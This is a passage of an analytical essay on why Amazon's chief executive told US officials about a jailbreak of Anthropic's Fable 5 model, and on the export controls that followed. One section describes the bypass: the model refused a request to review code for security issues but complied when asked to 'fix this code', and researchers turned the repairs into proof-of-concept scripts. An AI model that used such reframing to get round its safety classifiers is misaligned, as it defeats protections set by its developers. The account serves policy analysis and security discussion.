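Palihapitiya was describing who might benefit and did not say that Jassy called Bessent for this reason. But his argument explains how Amazon could gain from a warning about every lab, which the narrower version does not. Amazon already advertises Bedrock partly on its "governance and security controls". Complying with the June order also depended on the kind of check he describes. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut everyone out.

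The Miami Herald article describes a related advantage. It suggests that if a cloud company can set off government action against a lab by calling the treasury secretary, the large cloud companies have new leverage over the labs that depend on them.

Both advantages are speculative, and pursuing them would also have hurt Amazon. Stricter rules would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which together had promised AWS about $248 billion, and to the frontier model that Abbeel's group was building. Both labs were also preparing to list their shares, and investors would pay less for a company whose products needed official permission. The order itself did not help cloud companies. It made no exception for sales through AWS, and when the government began restoring customers' access on 26 June, it approved a list of organisations instead of relying on cloud companies to check identities.

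The timing also fits this explanation poorly. A company that wanted a law requiring identity checks would have to press for it over months, and Jassy does not ask for any rule in any account of his calls. He may have seen that a more cautious government would benefit AWS in the long run, which would have made the call easier to justify inside Amazon. But that does not explain why he raised a flaw in Fable 5 two days after its release.

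## Concern about security as a motive

Jassy may have thought officials ought to know what his researchers had found. In April, Anthropic had called a Mythos model too dangerous for general release. In June, it began selling a model of the same class to the public, relying on safeguards to block its dangerous abilities, and Amazon got past those safeguards within two days. Jassy could have reported this without considering Google's chips or OpenAI's market share.

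The reporting gives this explanation some support. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy was worried about all frontier models, and the *WIRED* reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes heard that Amazon regularly tests the models it hosts. If the tests were routine, nobody at Amazon had gone looking for something to use against Anthropic. But Kahn (2026) wrote on 15 June that Amazon's reason for testing Fable 5 remained unclear. Officials may have asked for the tests.

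The concern could also have been partly selfish. *AI安全还是商业背刺* (2026), a short column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dismisses the idea of a commercial plot and argues that Jassy feared for AWS, which would face unbearable defence costs if AI models became hacking tools. The column gives no figures, and "unbearable" is probably too strong. But AWS runs the systems of many other companies, so if AI made attacks easier, it would have to spend more on defence whichever lab's model the attackers used. This motive fits a warning about the whole industry better than a complaint about Anthropic.

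The main objection is that Amazon's finding was trivial. Many security specialists thought so within days. If they were right, people may suspect that Jassy had another purpose in taking it to the treasury secretary.

### What the researchers found

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Amazon did not publish their report, and a June episode of the Security Conversations podcast, *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess*, spent about 15 minutes on why it hadn't. Most of what outsiders know about the report comes from Anthropic and from the episode's guest, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had privately shown her the report.

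In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. Using known flaws is sensible because it lets researchers check the model's answers, but it leaves open how well Fable 5 would have done on code that nobody had examined.

In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates that a flaw is real. Defenders use such code to understand what they have to protect, but attackers can use it as a blueprint. Stamos said only the restricted Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help.

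Accounts differ slightly on this point. iClarified's *Amazon CEO May Have Triggered the Global Shutdown of Anthropic's Newest AI* (2026), which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*, reports no evidence that the researchers got Fable 5 to generate working exploit code. Anthropic, however, described the one demonstration on 30 June. Both accounts can be right if the *Journal* meant a usable attack and Anthropic meant a proof of concept.

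### Anthropic's tests and the outside experts

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, and not to anything unique to Mythos.

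Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. But it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the report and could have repeated the comparison. Neither has publicly disputed the result.

A more serious problem is that the tasks may have been too easy to tell the models apart. Mowshowitz suggests a harder test, using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. A tester who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it with Fable 5, using Amazon's technique. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the technique would add nothing for an attacker. No such result is public. So far, Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but they make it only likely that the technique was harmless too.

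Moussouris agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the report, and later wrote in a post for Luta Security that other frontier models would find the same bugs. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. But she is hard to dismiss as a partisan of the company, since she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, and she set up the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders who report flaws. Kahn reports that an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking complained that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that complaint doesn't address her claims about the code.

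Her verdict contains a tension, because she introduces the report as a paper on ways of bypassing guardrails and then denies that it describes a bypass. By her own account, Fable 5 refused at first, so Amazon did get the model to do something its safeguards were blocking. Her main objection is that the safeguards should never have blocked it, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check the repair. She also predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defence. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often, which is roughly the problem she had in mind.

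Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the *Journal* that Amazon's report showed Fable 5 could find bugs in at least four programs. GeekWire quotes him as calling the information "still a long way from dangerous". Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so Morris may have been judging a description of it.

The same limit applies to the best-known protest, an open letter that Stamos organised. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the group sent the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and Cairncross on Sunday 14 June. It had just over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Early signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos,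 the computer scientist Paul Vixie and a security researcher at Nvidia. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak allowed only the kind of code review that several other models would do.

Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so they had to rely on her, Anthropic and the press for information about the particular flaw. The letter is strong evidence of what experienced defenders thought about AI models in general and the export controls, but much weaker evidence about the flaw itself.

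### The government's tests

According to iClarified's summary, the *Journal* reported that security researchers tested Amazon's findings before officials decided to restrict access. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it became clear that somebody needed to deal with the issue. The official did not say when those tests took place, and they may or may not be the ones the *Journal* reported.

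Nobody has published the results or named the testers. That weekend, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*) pointed out that the reporting mentioned only senior White House officials and gave no sign that specialists at the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had taken part in the decision.

Those two agencies were certainly involved afterwards, when they judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Their judgment is the best evidence on the government's side, because both have the technical staff to assess the changes. However, the account of it comes from one unnamed official, and an agency can find that a company has not closed a gap without thinking that anyone could do much harm through it.

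Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, published on the day the government lifted the controls. If it is accurate, the agency thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had got past, so it is hard to believe that its staff saw the flaw as an emergency.

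Based on the public evidence, Amazon found a real safeguard failure, but the failure gave attackers little or nothing they couldn't already get from other models. An official with access to the government's results might have reason to disagree, but no official has explained what they were.

### Whether Jassy could have been sincere about a minor flaw

None of these assessments existed when Jassy spoke to Bessent. He had his own researchers' work, and quite possibly only a summary of it. Somebody could have told him, accurately, that Amazon had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one, without adding that older models would have done the same. That description alone would have alarmed a listener, and no account of the affair includes whether Jassy was told about the older models.

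Jassy may also have worried that a safeguard had failed at all, regardless of what got through. Mowshowitz illustrates this argument with a bear that escapes its cage and eats two flowers. The bear has hurt nobody, but the keeper still has to explain why it was out. Mowshowitz accepts the argument for many AI failures but rejects it here, because he thinks Fable 5 was working as Anthropic intended.

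Anthropic's account of its classifiers partly supports him. Anthropic designed them to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and made that margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the analogy, the bear was out of its cage but still inside a second fence.

But a tester outside Anthropic could not easily see how much of the margin was left. Amazon's researchers saw a model refuse a task and later do it. They could reasonably have wondered what else it would do, especially since the safeguards were almost the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

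Mowshowitz objects that Amazon knew better. He blames the company for research that it "knew damn well was harmless" and that others could easily find alarming. Some of the evidence supports him. According to Moussouris, the researchers ran the same code through Opus and Mythos, so Amazon's own report included a comparison with an older public model. Amazon also uses Anthropic's models to look for flaws in its own software, according to iClarified, so its engineers knew roughly what the earlier ones could do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's launch announcement had clearly warned of jailbreaks at about this level.

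The objection works better against the researchers than against Jassy. A security engineer who compares several models should notice when they all give the same answer, but a chief executive may never see the comparison. Mowshowitz leans towards a misunderstanding rather than bad faith as the explanation. He was less certain at first, writing in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that he did not understand why Jassy had called, and that it was possible, though unlikely, that the threat was real and the White House was right.

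Anthropic's own warnings can be used to answer Mowshowitz. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company had described Fable 5 as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, the model it had held back in April. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that non-technical decision-makers had been hearing for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous. Willison was explaining the government's overreaction, but Jassy had heard the same warnings, probably in more detail than most people because he headed an early Mythos partner.

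Mowshowitz could answer that Anthropic had warned both that the unguarded model was dangerous and that people would find minor jailbreaks of the guarded one. Anyone who believed the first warning should have given some weight to the second. Still, it is reasonable to trust a company more when it admits that its product is dangerous than when it gives assurances about the safeguards, because those assurances help sell the product. Sacks would disagree, since he thinks Anthropic profits from fear.

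Some of the critics' evidence supports Jassy's concern. The open letter's signatories wrote, in a passage Kahn quotes, that AI had been "generating working exploits at superhuman levels since last year". Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model at a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine", meaning to lock its data as an extortionist would. Both were arguing that restricting Fable 5 was pointless. But if they are right about the other models, Jassy had good grounds for the broad worry that his company's side attributes to him, though Fable 5 was a poor example because it had stricter safeguards than the models that could do the same things.

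### Telling the maker first

Researchers who find a flaw in a product customarily tell its maker first, and often allow weeks or months for a repair before they publish any details. This protects users, because a flaw that becomes public before it is fixed helps attackers. Moussouris helped write the international standards for this practice.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic before Jassy spoke to the White House. If so, Amazon followed part of the custom. It departed from the custom by giving Anthropic two days at most, and nobody has reported that the two companies had agreed on a deadline.

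However, Jassy spoke to officials privately and published nothing, so he gave attackers no help and did not cause the harm that the custom exists to prevent. Researchers also sometimes involve a government body when a flaw affects many companies. Anthropic could fairly complain that Amazon had bypassed it, but not that Amazon had exposed its users.

The custom also fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A company that repairs a program on its customers' machines has to wait for millions of people to install the update. An AI developer can change a classifier on its own servers, so a shorter deadline is reasonable. Kahn describes Amazon's technique as simple, which means that other people were likely to discover it. On the scale that the companies later drafted, the finding would probably score high for ease of discovery but low for added ability. A careful researcher might have wanted a repair within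 days, but that score would not have been a reason to contact a cabinet member.

In June the industry had no such scale. Anthropic itself conceded that developers had no agreed way to rank jailbreaks and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Official procedures were also inadequate for ordinary software flaws. In May, members of the US House of Representatives (2026) had written to Cairncross asking him to plan for the large number of flaws AI was finding, because existing processes could not cope. Anthropic did not announce its programme for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 until 30 June, when it also announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night.

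These gaps would excuse an independent researcher more than they excuse Amazon, which was Anthropic's host and investor and could reach its engineers without a public form. But they make it easier to understand why a worried executive, with no number showing that a jailbreak was minor, would treat it as a matter for the government.

The open letter's signatories asked the government to follow something like the researchers' custom. Defense One (2026) lists transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" among their recommendations. Anthropic says the administration had allowed 90 minutes. Jassy sets no deadline in any account of his calls, so the officials who set one are mostly to blame for the lack of time to make a repair.

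### Going to a cabinet member

A technical finding would normally go to technical staff, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jassy took this one to Treasury Secretary Bessent, which suggests that he saw the flaw as a policy question or wanted the warning to be taken seriously. He may also have only been following directions, since White House officials reportedly sent him to Bessent.

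Bessent was also an unlikely choice for someone who wanted to hurt Anthropic. According to Axios, he had warned about Mythos early, but he had also worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to restore the company's contact with the administration after its dispute with the Pentagon. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have been more receptive. After the shutdown, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he boasted of having kicked Anthropic out of his building "forever".

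The speed of the approach is harder to interpret. It could reflect fear of an imminent attack, a wish to get credit for the warning, or the chance that Jassy was already speaking to officials that day. Amazon's other behaviour does not suggest an emergency. Nobody has reported that AWS stopped selling Fable 5, or asked Anthropic to let it stop, between the discovery and the government's order. Amazon's contract may not have allowed that, and customers could have bought the model elsewhere. But a company that thought Fable 5 too dangerous to leave on sale over a weekend would probably have tried. Jassy's concern, if it was sincere, was more likely moderate, the kind an executive would raise on a call that was already scheduled.

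## Amazon's dealings with the government as a motive

If officials had asked Amazon what it thought of Fable 5, a moderate worry would have been enough to make Jassy speak, and he would have needed hardly any motive of his own. If nobody asked, he may have called to volunteer the finding because Amazon depends on the government's goodwill. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company may agree to run tests for officials because it wants to stay in favour with them.

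### Whether officials asked for the tests

The claim that officials approached Amazon first comes from Politico. Its unnamed source, whom Nolan describes as familiar with Amazon's discussions, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. "Feedback" could mean a formal request to attack the safeguards, or an official asking on the phone what Amazon thought of Fable 5. Nolan still wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request or entirely on its own initiative.

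A source went further, telling Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon, and possibly other companies, to test Fable 5. The source said Amazon agreed because companies do what the White House asks, and that it happened to be the first to find a way past the safeguards. This account would fit the reported calls from five other companies at about the same time. But Mowshowitz does not identify the source or say how the person knows this, and it may be the same person who spoke to Politico.

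The government had a practical reason to ask Amazon. In early June the White House had issued an executive order inviting AI companies to submit new models for government review before release, but according to Mowshowitz, the testing process behind the order was not due to start until 31 July. Officials who wanted a quick opinion on Fable 5 could have turned to Amazon, whose engineers already had the model running. But the Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable 5 without finding significant concerns, according to a *New York Times* article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

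Amazon's statement about governments seeking its counsel doesn't settle the question, because it describes only a general habit.

Other accounts suggest that Amazon acted on its own. Lowell heard that the company regularly tests models running on its software. Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy mentioned the flaw to officials on a call about something else, and they suggested that he tell Bessent. If the White House had commissioned the tests, someone there should have expected the results. The simplest reading of this account is that the finding was news to the people on the call, though one office may have requested the tests without telling another.

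Taylor Budowich, a former deputy White House chief of staff, also described Amazon as acting on its own initiative. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that Amazon "felt compelled to blow the whistle" on Anthropic's conduct. He was defending the administration and gave no source.

### David Sacks's "trusted partner"

On 13 June, Sacks posted the best-known account of how the finding reached the government. He wrote, as quoted by the Miami Herald, that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, "who was testing Fable", had come forward with a jailbreak, but he did not name the partner. The *Times* reported that several technology companies had spoken to the White House, but that people familiar with the matter considered a message from Jassy the most influential.

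"Came forward" suggests that the partner took the initiative, but the post doesn't specify who wanted the tests. The phrase could also describe a partner that reported a problem after being asked to run the tests.

Sacks was probably repeating what others had told him. He had recently left his post as the White House's AI czar and now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. According to the *Times*, he said he had spoken to many people inside and outside the administration about the order. He also had a reason to stress the partner's credibility, because Anthropic was arguing the finding was trivial, and that argument sounds weaker if the finding came from a company Anthropic trusted.

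Several officials privately told the *Times* that a document in which Amazon explained its concerns was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. Sacks, meanwhile, was publicly vouching for the partner, which was apparently Amazon. The officials may simply have disagreed with the order and wanted reporters to know it.

An informal request for Amazon's opinion is quite plausible, since a single curious official could have made one. The stronger claim, that the White House commissioned an attack on Fable 5's safeguards, depends on Mowshowitz's source.

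A formal request would explain why Amazon ran the tests and passed on the result, but not why Jassy reported it to Bessent himself, since an engineer could have sent the report to whoever had asked for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amazon was partly trying to curry favour, and that a personal report would help build the relationship.

### Amazon's interests in Washington

Amazon had reasons to want the administration's goodwill, because its cloud business, AWS, sells to the government on a large scale. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose AWS as one of four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing capacity for US government customers.

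Amazon also had disputes with the government. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission case accusing it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent. The commission had brought a broader antitrust case against Amazon in 2023 over how it runs its online shop, and the judge later set the trial for February 2027.

In April 2025, a news report said that Amazon planned to show customers how much tariffs added to prices. The White House called the idea hostile, and President Trump complained to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Amazon said the same day that it would not go ahead. This episode makes it easier to believe that Amazon would respond quickly to a request from the White House, though it doesn't show what Jassy was thinking fourteen months later.

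Amazon was not unusual in this. On 30 June Fortune wrote that Anthropic, unlike nearly every other major technology company, had refused to flatter or appease the White House. The other companies had seen what could happen if they refused too. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

Amazon may have felt especially exposed because it both hosted Anthropic and was one of its largest investors. If officials had later learned that Amazon had told only Anthropic about a flaw in Fable 5, they might have concluded that Amazon was protecting Anthropic. Telling them early would have avoided that suspicion. This is probably the most specific form of the good-standing explanation. Under it, Jassy would have had a reason to report a flaw in Anthropic's model that he might not have had with another company's. But it is an inference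 from Amazon's position, and no one familiar with the company has been quoted giving this reason.

None of the main accounts of the call connects it to a contract, a court case or a decision Amazon was waiting for. Only Mowshowitz links it to Amazon's standing in Washington, in a general remark about currying favour. It is also not obvious how a tip about an AI model would have helped Amazon in an antitrust trial.

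A wish to please officials explains why Jassy might have been ready to share the finding once he had it. But like Dellinger's explanation, it doesn't account for the timing of his call, because Amazon always wants something from the government and would have had the same motive on almost any date.

Wanting to be useful to officials would explain the call with far fewer assumptions than wanting to hurt Anthropic. Jassy would only have needed to believe that the call would do Amazon some good and Anthropic little harm, without gaining billions from it.

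If Jassy was seeking goodwill, it is not clear that he got much. The press reported Amazon's part in the affair within a day or two, and officials soon criticised its evidence. Mowshowitz wrote that the White House had thrown Amazon "under the bus". Herrera and Nolan reported on 18 June that Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations. An Amazon engineer told them that some employees were joking that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry they had never got to use Fable 5.

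### Mowshowitz's reconstruction

Mowshowitz thinks a harmless result may have come to seem alarming as it passed from Amazon's researchers to Jassy and then to Bessent. He presumes that the White House asked Amazon whether it could get any information useful for a cyberattack out of Fable 5. The literal answer was yes, and Amazon gave it. He thinks Amazon should have said instead that this was the wrong question, or that a yes did not mean what officials would think it meant.

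According to Moussouris, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces, Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Someone who compares the old code with the repaired code may see where the flaw was and learn how to attack systems that still run the old version.

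A treasury secretary would reasonably have worried on hearing only that Amazon had got past the safeguards, and not that Fable 5 had repaired some faulty code when asked. By 13 June, Axios's sources were saying that Amazon had gained access to portions of the Mythos model "that pose a national security threat".

The *Times* article gives the reconstruction some support. Its sources said Jassy's message was the most influential of the warnings, and several of them found Amazon's written explanation misleading. If they were right, the government gave great weight to a chief executive's account of a technical matter and had a misleading document to check it against.

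A misunderstanding between Jassy and Bessent cannot fully explain what happened. Officials had the night and most of the next day to consult specialists. Amodei told them before the order that the bypass was narrow, and they did not accept his explanation. If a misunderstanding had been the only problem, that conversation should have largely cleared it up. Officials must also have distrusted Anthropic or had other reasons to act.

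Mowshowitz presumes that Amazon's part was accidental, perhaps the result of a misunderstanding, but by about 17 June he was confident that the White House had acted largely out of "ideological pettiness". He based this on what officials had told reporters about Anthropic's politics and manner. One had complained to Axios that the company "screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had not learned to "appreciate the ideological differences".

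### Whether officials wanted a pretext

Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that the affair was "a pure hit job from the White House", in which officials were looking for an excuse to act against Anthropic and Amazon gave them one when they asked. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board wrote that the administration appeared either to have overreacted to Amazon's report or to have used it as a pretext to renew its feud with Anthropic.

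The best evidence for a pretext is that, before Fable 5 went on sale, officials had reportedly threatened Anthropic with the same measure over foreign access to Mythos. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays the *Washington Post*'s report that officials began considering export controls when Anthropic went several days without identifying the roughly 50 organisations it had added to the approved list.

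Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* took the *Post*'s story to mean that the order was already "locked and loaded" and that Amazon's finding was the last straw. The article also noted the *Post*'s disclosure that Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. The point is fair, because the *Post*'s account, in which the government was about to act anyway, makes Amazon's tip seem less important. However, Axios separately reported the earlier threat, citing the White House.

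The earlier quarrel explains the scope of the order better than Amazon's finding does. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to have taken Mythos 5 down as well, even if the jailbreak had been serious. Officials still angry about foreign access to Mythos would have had an obvious reason to include it.

Officials may have been sincerely worried both about who had Mythos and about how easily people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's finding could then have prompted an order they already thought justified. That would not quite make the finding a pretext, because a pretext hides the real reason for an action.

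A White House official told Axios, "We never wanted this to happen", and said that innovation was the administration's first priority but that it had been left with no choice. The same official said the dispute with the Pentagon was completely unrelated. Sacks wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release, according to a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder.

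Denials from the people responsible for a decision are weak evidence, and these denials also seem to conflict with Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline. But officials say they had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and they could have preferred that while still wanting it offline that night.

The government's other actions are better evidence for the denial. The *Times* reported that some officials had been looking for a way out of the dispute with Anthropic in recent weeks, and that White House and intelligence officials were pushing forward a classified contract between the company and the National Security Agency. Officials who wanted to destroy Anthropic would be unlikely to arrange for a spy agency to rely on it. The government also lifted the controls after eighteen days, though it could have kept them for much longer.

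Accounts of the agency's role differ. The *Post* reported that the agency had pushed for emergency controls before the launch, while the *Times*'s sources said the agency's officials were not involved in Friday's decision. Both can be true if the agency made its case earlier and others made the decision. An agency that wanted to use Mythos itself might also have wanted to keep foreigners from accessing it.

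Some people in the administration probably wanted to make peace with Anthropic, while others were glad of a reason to act against it. The *Times* found that senior Pentagon officials were still upset with the company. Amazon's finding would have strengthened the second group, whatever Jassy intended.

The pretext theory bears on Jassy's motives mainly through its claim that Amazon supplied the excuse on request. If officials told him why they wanted it, he knowingly helped them attack a company that Amazon partly owned, most likely to stay in the administration's favour. No source has described such a conversation. If officials asked for a test without explaining why, they used Amazon, and Jassy's part was innocent. Mowshowitz's brief sketch of the theory allows for both possibilities.

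### Whether Jassy could have foreseen the shutdown

No one has reported whether Jassy knew about the government's earlier threat of export controls, which makes his intentions harder to judge. He may have known, since Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and an early Mythos partner, and he was in contact with the White House. But the government made the threat to Anthropic, and news accounts of it appeared only after the shutdown.

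Even if Jassy knew about the earlier dispute, he might not have expected the order. That dispute had ended with Anthropic cutting off one company and the government imposing no controls, so he might have expected officials to make threats again, Anthropic to change something and Fable 5 to stay on sale.

The government's public policy also made a shutdown seem unlikely. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed an executive order on advanced AI because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The White House then issued a slimmed-down version that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing. Days later, Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its models. To expect a shutdown, Jassy would have had to predict that the administration would abandon this policy within days.

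This would have been unexpected from Bessent, who, according to Axios, had helped finish that executive order. Lutnick signed the letter at Trump's direction. If Jassy thought he was dealing with Bessent, he may have expected a much milder response than the one Trump chose.

Jassy could not have been sure of a mild response either. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to be labelled one, so he knew it was willing to use unusual powers against the company. He could easily have foreseen angry calls to Anthropic, and a request to pause Fable 5 was a real possibility, but an order that took both models offline worldwide was much harder to predict. A source told Axios that even the later talks involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

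Officials' explanation would make the order even harder to foresee. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the concerns. The source who said the order "would have never happened" gave a similar explanation. If that is right, the outcome depended on conversations that had not yet taken place when Jassy called, though there are signs that officials had decided before they heard Amodei's case.

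Amodei is a useful comparison. His company had reportedly received the earlier threat, and he spoke to several senior officials on the day of the order. Yet, according to a US official, he understood only after the letter arrived that the models would have to go offline. Mowshowitz points out that when Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, this could have meant anything from mild displeasure to ruin. Mowshowitz guesses that Amodei would have given way if somebody had plainly told him the consequences of refusing.

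Jassy may have understood the administration better than Amodei did, since Amazon had worked harder to get along with it. But he spoke a day earlier, before there was any deadline or demand, and apparently to officials who had not yet decided what to do.
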